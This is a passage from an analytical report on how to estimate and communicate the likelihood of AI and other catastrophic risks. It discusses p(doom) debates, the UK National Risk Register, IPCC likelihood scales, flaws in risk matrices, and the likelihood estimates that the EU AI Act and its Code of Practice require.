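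Readers then interpret the same figure in opposite ways. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her p(doom) as 15% and called this optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Many people also round small figures to zero, yet the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1 chance in 263, and most people would refuse to board an aircraft with those odds of crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the process as experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears.

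### When the loss swamps the likelihood

A more disciplined reader multiplies the likelihood of extinction by the number of people who would die. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify very expensive precautions, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight.

Some philosophers also count everyone who might be born later. If that is 10 million billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to 10 million expected deaths, and the precautions look justified again. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. If the loss is big enough, almost any likelihood above zero justifies the precautions, so estimating it serves no purpose.

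The reasoning also undermines itself, because a ban on advanced AI might slightly raise the risk of extinction, for instance by leaving its development to a less careful country. If the stakes are vast, the case for a ban depends on whether the tiny probability that it saves humanity is larger than the tiny probability that it causes extinction, and nobody can measure either.

This criticism applies only to people who rely on minute probabilities. Someone who believes the tournament's 3% can justify acting on it without counting unborn generations, because people routinely insure against smaller risks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a real 1% risk would have drastic consequences for policy, but they object, as before, that nothing supports the 3%.

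To decide on a measure, a government also needs to know how much the measure would change the risk, and p(doom) is only an estimate of the overall risk. One reader of their essay gave the example of asteroids. Suppose astronomers put the chance of an impact near zero because they expect engineers to deflect anything dangerous. Cancelling the deflection programme because of that estimate would be a mistake. People can at least calculate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody acted, but it's unclear what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell. Hubinger's figure raises the same difficulty, since a reader has to know which safeguards he was assuming away.

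### The case for giving a number anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments assume a likelihood even when they refuse to state one. A government that rejects a precaution because of its cost is acting as if the risk were too unlikely to justify that cost, and one that adopts it is acting as if the risk were likely enough. Stating the number lets other people challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a public justification before it restricts people, so adopting a restriction carries a heavier burden of proof than rejecting it. That is a defensible rule for deciding who must produce evidence when the risk is unknown, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

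Verbal descriptions of risk are also less clear than they seem. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano told his audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer kills about a quarter of Canadians, so his remark, taken literally, implies a higher lifetime risk from AI. His estimate of 10% for the next year would compound to 27% over three years if the annual risk stayed constant, but a listener can't tell whether he meant this by "high risk". Wells summarised the lectures as a warning that AI "will probably kill most of us", which suggests a probability above 50%.

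Stating estimates as numbers can reveal contradictions that would go unnoticed in words. Someone might put the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted attack that blacks out the whole country at 1%, then say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the figure they gave.

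Repeated forecasts also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides at the time. But these forecasters could watch troop movements, and their question would have an answer within months. A rising p(doom) could reflect new evidence or a change in mood, and there is no date by which the outcome will settle the question.

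Holding forecasters accountable works best for predictions about the steps that lead towards a catastrophe. Those who keep underestimating AI progress, as the superforecasters did, deserve less trust about its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this use of forecasting if the questions are meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

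Another reader of their essay objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know this. They promised to argue the point in later essays. Any such argument would have to compare the risk with and without restrictions, and they don't trust that kind of judgement when other people make it.

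They also list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but openly leave out reasons why they might underestimate it because, they argue, only high estimates are being used to limit people's freedom. This makes sense as a test for people who propose restrictions, but it can't support the conclusion that published estimates are too high.

### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Both sides could agree on measures that make sense at every plausible likelihood. Suppose a government ignores future generations and values the loss from extinction at $8 quadrillion, or $1 million for each person alive. One measure costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk, while another costs $10 trillion and removes 20%.

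| Likelihood of extinction | Value of the $1 billion measure | Value of the $10 trillion measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8 billion | $0.16 trillion |
| 0.1% | $80 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 1% | $800 billion | $16 trillion |
| 10% | $8 trillion | $160 trillion |

The cheap measure is worth its cost in every row. The expensive one breaks even at about 0.6%, so two of the four forecasters would support it and two would oppose it. Averaging their estimates doesn't settle the disagreement, because the arithmetic mean of 2.8% favours the measure and the geometric mean of 0.3% counts against it. A government that chose the expensive measure because of "the average estimate" would be relying on the choice of the arithmetic mean over the geometric mean.

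The case for even the cheap measure depends on a guess about how well it works. If it removed only 0.1% of the risk, its cost would exceed its expected benefit at the lowest likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose a stricter test, under which governments should choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways wanted the policies to be adequate if the risk is high, too. This is harder to achieve, because a policy such as better protection against cyberattacks is useful in any case but would be a poor response on its own to a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

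The critics' position has developed as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing fast. They take seriously that AI may automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They want institutions reformed and regard society's ability to withstand shocks as the most neglected protection, and none of these views requires an estimate of the likelihood of extinction.

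In Patel's interview, Christiano says he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. People who disagree about the chance of extinction could still agree on preventing theft, because a company has good reason to do that whether the chance is 0.01% or 10%. They would disagree about pausing the research, which could delay useful products and give competitors an advantage. Whether the pause is worth it depends on the chance of extinction, which nobody has found a way to check.

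## The UK National Risk Register and climate reports: how likelihood scales work and fail

Someone who doesn't trust a figure such as 3% can choose a level on a scale instead, such as "low" or "1% to 5%". The British government uses such a scale to score national emergencies, climate scientists use one for their findings, and AI companies and regulators have adopted others. A scale lets assessors admit that they can't give a precise figure, but it can put two risks in the wrong order, and readers can interpret its levels differently.

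### How the British government scores a risk

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the United Kingdom. The newest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out in July and has 95 entries. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains how officials score them.

For each entry, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they find plausible after discarding very unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For deliberate attacks they use two years, because such threats change faster. They convert the percentage into a score from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including injury to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services.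 The table's impact examples come from the previous edition, *National Risk Register* (UK government, 2025).

| Score | Chance in the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
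| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The UK National Risk Register scores a pandemic 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The likelihood score is for a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill, so a milder pandemic could be more likely.

On both the likelihood and deaths scales, each step is about five times the one before. If each likelihood band covered 20 percentage points instead, most of the entries would fall in the lowest one. The UK government explains that the top likelihood band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

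Officials plot the two scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The different periods make the matrix harder to read because equally likely risks can get different scores. Suppose a flood and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance in any year. The flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the cyberattack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. Two years is a sensible limit for forecasting what attackers will do, but officials could convert both estimates to a yearly chance before plotting them.

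Officials also rate their confidence in each score, considering the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind it and outside events that could change the score. In the 2025 edition, each risk's page shows the uncertainty as lines extending from a dot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a 2026 entry for a mass computer failure with a likelihood range of 1% to over 25%, covering three of the five bands. The main matrix shows this risk only as a number in the 5% to 25% column, so readers who look only at the matrix won't see how uncertain the likelihood is.

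### Why AI isn't on the matrix

AI has no entry of its own on the matrix, which the government keeps for "acute" risks, meaning separate events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-running problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. *Chronic Risks Analysis* (UK government, 2025) covers 26 such risks, including AI, climate change and antibiotic resistance. It says they are treated separately because they last so long and are so entangled with other systems that assessments based on probability are less effective.

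For these risks, officials review the evidence, imagine how each problem could develop and map how it could make other risks worse, but they don't assign a likelihood score. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the government's method, also recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty. Officials can use scenarios to find missing preparations, but not to judge whether an expensive one is worth its cost.

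AI still affects the matrix indirectly. The departments responsible for acute risks have to show how chronic risks make them worse. The UK government's example is AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The published scores don't show how much of a cyberattack's likelihood comes from AI.

The government's reason suits gradual effects, such as the spread of false information, better than sudden ones. Losing control of an AI system could be an emergency that starts on a particular date. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that AI was on the chronic list and that these scenarios were in a department's separate register of AI risks. Leaving them off the matrix may be right, since nobody has a sound way to estimate their likelihood,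 but the missing score doesn't mean the government thinks the likelihood is low.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, rates the likelihood of a finding separately from the strength of its evidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out the two scales in a 2010 guidance note for the panel's authors.

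| Term | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The bands in the climate reports overlap, so "likely" means "at least 66%". Their scale suits scientific findings, many of which are close to certain, but it can't show how much rare disasters differ in likelihood. A 0.3% chance of an epidemic and a one-in-a-billion chance would both be "exceptionally unlikely". The British scale distinguishes small chances better, but gives 26% and 99% the same score.

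The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level, which isn't a probability, by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and how far different lines of evidence agree. In 2021, for example, the panel reported with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. "Likely" describes the chance that the true figure lies in that range, and "high confidence" describes the evidence for that judgment.

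Under the guidance, authors also need a quantitative basis for giving a likelihood, such as statistics, a model or a structured survey of experts. When they know only the direction or rough size of a change, they should give a confidence level without a likelihood. If they understand the process too poorly even for that, they should describe the evidence and how far it agrees. The panel has told authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

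For very high emissions, for example, the panel's 2021 report gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets collapse. The report gave this larger rise low confidence and no likelihood. A planner choosing a site for a power station can't compare this rise with a break-even likelihood, but can still prepare for the possibility of 2 metres, perhaps by leaving room to raise the sea wall later.

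Readers may confuse the two scales. "Low confidence" in a disaster sounds like "unlikely", but it means the evidence is too poor to say much either way.

### Rating the knowledge behind a number

For AI, Wilson and colleagues recommend rating knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. The rating comes from Flage and Aven, two Norwegian risk researchers, who proposed the criteria for it in 2009.

| What the assessor considers | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
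|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broadly agree | Disagree |
| The process itself | Well understood | Poorly understood |
| Models | Accurate enough | Missing or inaccurate |

Knowledge is strong if it meets every relevant condition in the middle column, weak if any condition in the last column applies, and moderate otherwise. Two risks can therefore both have a 2% likelihood even though one estimate deserves much more trust than the other.

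Wilson and colleagues, who study AI tools that help employers choose job applicants, stress that the rating doesn't measure the quality of the assessment, because a careful assessor with little data should report weak knowledge. Their review of research on such tools suggests that many assessors fail to report even simpler kinds of uncertainty. Only one of 21 common measures of fairness could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the results included no estimate of how much they might vary.

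Such variation can change the conclusion. Under a legal rule of thumb, hiring counts as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. In Wilson and colleagues' example, two tools both average 85%, but the one with more variable results is over 60% more likely to fall below the limit. They add that no evidence shows 80% is a better limit than 70% or 90%. Measuring the tools more precisely wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about where to set the limit.

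The rating isn't very informative for the most severe AI risks. Waymo's injury rate would probably count as strong knowledge, but the estimates for ransomware, epidemics and extinction would all be rated weak because each has at least one serious weakness. Someone comparing them would need to know which conditions each one fails. The ransomware estimate fails mainly for lack of data, which researchers could collect, while the extinction estimate fails every condition.

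### Risks in the wrong order

Combining likelihood and impact on a matrix causes a separate problem. Suppose a company uses likelihood bands of 1% to 5% and 5% to 25%, and puts every loss between $100 million and $1 billion in one band.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Likelihood band | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1% | $110 million | 5% to 25% | $5.6 million |
| B | 4.9% | $900 million | 1% to 5% | $44.1 million |

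The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is about eight times as large. A's likelihood is only 0.2 percentage points higher, but that puts it in a higher likelihood level. The losses differ far more, but both fall in the same impact level, so the matrix treats them as equal. Expected losses can differ even more between risks in the same cell. A 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 5% chance of losing $1 billion get the same rating, although the second has 50 times the expected loss.

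In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, published in 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined how far better design could prevent such errors. He took the size of a risk to be its probability times its loss, measured both from zero upwards, and coloured the cells green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. He then asked for three properties:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
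- A small increase in probability and loss can't move a risk straight from green to red.
- Cells that contain equally large risks have the same colour, as far as the other rules allow.

Cox proved that a three-colour matrix can have all these properties only if the cells in the lowest likelihood column and the lowest loss row are all green, and the next column and row contain no red. On a five-by-five grid, at least nine of the 25 cells must therefore be green and at most nine can be red.

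The lowest likelihood column can't be red because it includes chances close to zero. Even when the loss is enormous, some risks in that column are smaller than some risks in a green cell, so a designer who colours "very rare but catastrophic" red breaks the first rule. The British register's lowest band, "under 0.2%", has the same problem because it includes both a 1 in 600 chance and a 1 in 6 billion chance.

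This result depends on treating expected loss as the correct measure of risk. Kaplan and Garrick rejected that measure, and a government may reasonably give a rare catastrophe high priority whatever its expected loss. If it does, it should say that it puts severity first, so that readers don't mistake the colours for a ranking by expected loss.

Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. In one example, probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, each axis has a boundary at 0.5, and the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.1 and loss 0.65 gets a medium rating because its loss is high, although its expected loss is only 0.065. A risk with probability 0.35 and loss 0.4 gets a low rating, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one. Real risks often show a weaker form of this inverse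 relationship between probability and loss, since small accidents are more common than disasters.

**Arithmetic with scores.** Some organisations also calculate with the scores, which adds further errors. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (UK government, 2026), written for public bodies that build or buy AI systems, tells teams to multiply a likelihood score by an impact score. A catastrophe with a likelihood under 5% (1 × 5) then gets the same score of 5 as a negligible problem with a likelihood over 80% (5 × 1). A 4% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance also get the same likelihood score.

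Averages can mislead too. For security reasons, the 2025 register combines some sensitive attacks into groups and plots each group at its average score. If one attack has a 0.5% chance and another has a 12% chance, they score 2 and 4, and the average is 3, which means a chance of 1% to 5%. But preparing for this kind of attack in general requires knowing the chance of at least one, which is 12.4% if the attacks are independent.

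### One word, several meanings

Words cause trouble even without a matrix. Each of these organisations has defined "unlikely".

| Scale | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|
| IPCC | 0% to 33% |
| American intelligence agencies | 20% to 45% |
| British intelligence assessors | 25% to 35% |
| British government's AI toolkit | 5% to 20% |

The two British definitions don't overlap. The register's labels also conflict. Its 2026 guide calls a likelihood of 5% to 25% "high", as does the local matrix in Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026). The 2025 edition calls the same band "highly unlikely", following the intelligence assessors, and Infosecurity Magazine used that wording for 2026. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), written for workplace emergency planners, reported that a pandemic and a failure of the water supply both had "a high likelihood of occurring". "High" makes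 sense beside the other risks in the register, but a reader who sees only the word could take it to mean more likely than not.

Scores have the same problem. A 10% chance gets a 4 in the national register and a 2 in the AI toolkit.

People can interpret a likelihood phrase very differently when it has no definition. In 1951, American intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the report, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

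A much larger experiment by Budescu, Por and colleagues in 2014 covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Members of the public read sentences from climate reports and gave the probabilities they thought were intended. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely than it was defined to mean, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning in every sample.

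Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the numerical range appears beside the word. In 2019 Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people online. Without definitions, people's interpretations matched the official band 32% of the time on average. This rose to only 66% when the band appeared in brackets after the word. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, did not substantially improve accuracy. Most reports define their terms in a table near the front, which is probably little better than the link.

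Harris and Corner found in 2011 that people took the same likelihood word to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. An "unlikely" disaster may sound more probable than an "unlikely" inconvenience, even when the writer intended the same chance. AI risks range from a wrong answer to mass deaths, so readers may not interpret one set of words consistently across them.

### The case for scales

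Likelihood scales are practical because they are cheap. No government could afford a project as large as the Reactor Safety Study for each of 95 risks. With a common scale, officials from different departments can compare floods with cyberattacks in an afternoon and decide which risks need a proper model.

A coarse ranking is also often right. If risks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across the two cells that hold risks A and B, and likelihood and loss are unrelated, the matrix puts about 92% of pairs in the correct order. The errors are concentrated among risks near a boundary. This is good enough for a first sorting, but not for dividing a budget. Cox's example shows that the figure can be far lower when severe risks are rarer than mild ones.

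Such errors matter fairly little for the British government, because it uses its matrix to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A stockpile of generators is useful after a storm or a cyberattack, so it makes little difference which of the two ranks higher.

Defenders also argue that using a scale avoids implying precision. This is true when assessors choose a band directly because they can't narrow the likelihood further. It is less true of the register, where officials first estimate a percentage and then convert it to a band, which saves no work and hides part of their estimate. A band can also suggest more knowledge than a range would. Someone who thinks a likelihood is between 2% and 15% has to choose 1% to 5% or 5% to 25%, and either band excludes values they consider plausible.

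### Designing a better scale

Before choosing the levels, the designer should define the event and the period, and use the same period for every risk on a matrix. Otherwise assessors can lower a score by dividing a risk into parts. For example, a 12% chance of a major data leak somewhere in a government falls in the 5% to 25% band, but splitting it equally among four departments gives four risks of about 3%, each one band lower.

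The boundaries between likelihood bands should match the probabilities at which users' decisions change. The road authority that should grit above a 12.5% chance of ice can't decide from a forecast of "5% to 25%", but it could if there were a boundary at 12.5%. When a register has many users, no single set of boundaries can suit every decision, so the register should include the underlying range as well as the score. The same applies to the broad bands in probabilistic risk assessment for AI.

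Likelihood and loss should rise by the same factor from one level to the next. The British scale nearly does this for deaths, since both axes rise about fivefold. Adding the two scores then gives a ranking with a known error, except in the lowest and highest bands, which have no fixed width. If one risk's total is at least two points higher than another's, its expected number of deaths is always higher. If the totals differ by one, the order may be wrong by a factor of up to about five, and the assessor should go back to the original estimates.

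Risk assessments should give the probability range every time they use a likelihood word, as in "unlikely (5% to 20%)", and organisations that exchange assessments should agree on the definitions. This applies both to European regulators, who accept estimates in several formats, and to AI companies that call a risk "low".

Assessors should also rate the strength of their knowledge separately. When a range crosses several bands, they should show it as a line rather than a dot, including on the main matrix, since many readers won't open the individual pages.

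Finally, the form needs a space for "no likelihood given" and the reason. Without it, an assessor who has no idea of the likelihood may choose the middle score, which on the British register means a chance of between 1% and 5%. The assessor can still score the impact, so a severe risk with an unknown likelihood stays on the list.

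## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: rules that require an estimate but not a number

EU law requires companies that sell AI in the European Union to estimate some of its risks, but they may do so in words, on a scale or in numbers. The AI Act, passed in 2024, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*. Safety standards for other products use a similar definition, as Ziosi and colleagues note. But the Act doesn't explain what kind of probability it means or how to combine it with severity. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the EU has not published a method for calculating risk, either in its 2021 impact assessment or in more recent guidelines.

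### Who has to judge a likelihood, and when

The Act bans some uses of AI, places requirements on "high-risk" systems and leaves most other systems alone. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems with sensitive uses, such as helping judges to interpret the law. Article 6(3) lets a company remove a system with a sensitive use from the high-risk class if the system poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists conditions that suggest a low risk but gives no general test. If the system stays in the class, Article 9 requires the company to assess its risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

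Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed both because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| What a company has to judge | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Whether a use is banned because it is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm (Article 5) | Already in force |
| The risks of the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before that date |
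| Whether a system with a sensitive use is high-risk (Article 6(3)) | 2 December 2027 |
| The risks of a high-risk system (Article 9) | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the later date for older models. The amendment didn't suspend any duty that already applied, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

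A company that uses Article 6(3) will have to document its assessment before it sells the system, and national authorities will be able to ask for it. But a high-risk system already on sale when the rules start is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a system in November 2027 may therefore never have to make the Article 9 assessment for that design.

The amendment also bans AI systems that can make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the safeguards are inadequate. The ban applies even if the maker never intended the system to make them. It gives no numerical threshold for likelihood, but this matters less than it does for a rare disaster because a regulator can test the system by trying to produce the images.

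### Expected risk, balancing and severity first

Gasiola and colleagues describe three ways to combine likelihood and severity. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each harmful event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E).

A regulator using this rule treats a system as high-risk if the total exceeds a limit. Under a severity-first rule, the regulator estimates likelihood only for grave harms. The two rules can lead to opposite results, as in this invented example.

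| | Control software for a chemical plant | Customer service chatbot for a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Explosion costing €5 billion | Wrong refunds costing €2 million |
| Yearly likelihood | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 |
| Expected yearly loss | €0.5 million | €1.8 million |
| High-risk if the expected loss is over €1 million? | No | Yes |
| High-risk if the harm could exceed €100 million and its likelihood is over 1 in 100,000? | Yes | No |

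The explosion's low likelihood offsets its severity, so a measure of expected risk misses it. A probability-first rule, which covers only fairly likely harms, would also miss it.

The severity-first rule can also work with a vaguer estimate of the likelihood of an explosion, and it needs no likelihood estimate for the chatbot. Suppose engineers can only narrow the likelihood of an explosion to between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected loss is then between €100,000 and €5 million, so the estimate doesn't show whether the loss exceeds €1 million. But the whole range is above 1 in 100,000, which is enough to classify the software as high-risk.

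A company that wants an exemption would have to show that the likelihood of an explosion is below 1 in 100,000. For estimates that small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be larger than the estimate itself. Requiring a company to show this seems reasonable when the harm could cost billions, but a regulator shouldn't accept a calculation alone as proof.

A severity-first rule can miss small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. If a service costs 10 million people €50 each, no single loss comes near €100 million, but the total is €500 million. The regulator has to add up such losses before applying the severity limit.

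The third approach, a balancing analysis, also counts the benefits of the system and the costs of regulating it. If safety requirements would halve the expected loss from the chemical plant, saving €250,000 a year, and cost €100,000, they are worth imposing even though the expected loss is under €1 million. Requirements for the chatbot that would prevent a tenth of its losses, or €180,000, at a cost of €500,000 are not worth imposing. This is the break-even test applied to a regulation, and it is just as sensitive to the likelihood. If explosions happen once in 100,000 years instead of once in 10,000, the requirements for the plant save only €25,000 a year and are no longer worth their cost.

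Gasiola and colleagues think the Act both balances harms against benefits and puts severity ahead of likelihood. The Act bans most police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, however likely harm is in a particular case. It also bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion is the same in those cases. Their reading fits these rules, but the Act doesn't state it, so companies and regulators could still defend a different method.

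### How a company could choose a convenient estimate

Because companies classify their own systems, they have a reason to prefer methods that produce low figures. A company can get a lower figure by quoting the chance of harm in a single use instead of over a whole year. It can also look for harm less often. If two companies sell equally safe systems, the one that checks fewer uses will probably find fewer cases of harm.

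| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses checked | 100 | 1 million |
| Harmful cases found | 0 | 50 |
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0.005% |
| 95% upper bound | 3% | 0.006% |

If regulators use the observed frequency, Company A looks perfectly safe and Company B is worse off for having checked. Using the upper bound instead makes Company B look far safer and gives Company A a reason to collect more data. Gasiola and colleagues mention upper bounds as a cautious choice and lower bounds as a way to avoid unnecessary regulation. A lower bound would make the incentive problem worse, because it would be zero for any company that had seen no harm.

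Upper bounds are hard on small companies, which may not have enough users to show that a harmless product is safe. Regulators could accept test data or records from similar products, but would then have to check that the comparison was fair.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend that companies give estimates under several definitions of probability. This would make a convenient choice of definition easier to spot, but would not by itself prevent one, because somebody must decide which estimate counts when the estimates differ. If the company decides, it can still pick the lowest.

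### Harms without a common unit

For harms to people's rights, the likelihood may be easier to measure than the severity. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applications. Testers could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and find that the system wrongly rejects 2% of the women. To calculate an expected risk, they would also need a number for how bad each rejection is.

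Gasiola and colleagues explain why this number is hard to find. A loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, and may consist of the fear that someone will misuse the information later. The same loss can matter more to one person than another, and its effects may spread to people who never used the system. The European Commission concluded in its 2021 impact assessment that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

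Courts sometimes put a monetary value on a violation of rights. An EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. But an award to one person is little help in valuing free expression or fair elections.

Another option is to rank harms, for example as low, medium, high or very high, without giving them numerical values. Courts do something like this when they decide that one right outweighs another. But ranks can't be multiplied by likelihoods in a meaningful way, because the result depends on which numbers stand for the ranks, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer one set of numbers over another. If the four levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, a 10% chance of a medium harm has an expected harm of 0.2 and a 1% chance of a very high harm has an expected harm of 0.04, so the medium harm is the greater risk. If the levels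 count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the expected harms are 1 and 10, and the very high harm is the greater risk.

This is a strong argument for putting severity first when rights are at stake, because the regulator then needs to know only which harms exceed a severity threshold. Setting that threshold is a political decision that a better estimate of likelihood won't settle.

### What the Code asks of the largest models

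The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply, and the Commission published it in July 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the Code the default way to demonstrate compliance. But following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act, as the European Union noted when it amended the law.

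Companies that sign the Code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from their model, using state-of-the-art methods. The estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's examples:

- a score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a pair of words, such as "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high"
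- a pair of ranges, "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage"

Only the ranges can be compared with a break-even likelihood. A score of "moderate" doesn't show how likely a harm is, since a company could give the same score to a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster. "Unlikely" is little better without a range beside it, because its definition varies between official scales. Letting companies use words is still sensible for risks that nobody can quantify, but it would be safer if they had to explain why they couldn't give a range.

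The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define tiers based on what the model can do. A METR template, based largely on a draft of the Code, lists these risks as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't yet reached. Including risk estimates in a tier's definition is optional. So the company must estimate likelihoods and take them into account, but it doesn't have to say what likelihood would be too high.

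The Code also requires the decision to include an "appropriate" safety margin, but does not specify its size. The margin should account for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that people get around.

Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 40%. If outside testers have typically raised such scores by 15 percentage points with better tools, the model's real ability is probably about 55%, which is over the 50% threshold. The company should then treat any score above 35% as reaching the tier. Without a record of earlier tests, the company has to guess the margin.

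If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also send the EU's AI Office its reasons for going ahead and describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Describing those conditions is useful even when the company gives the likelihood only in words, because the regulator can then see what new evidence should prompt a review of the decision.

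Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that passes the next tier. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Unlike an estimate of a rare disaster, this forecast may prove right or wrong within a year or two. The AI Office could use the results to learn which companies underestimate their progress.

### What companies' own frameworks do

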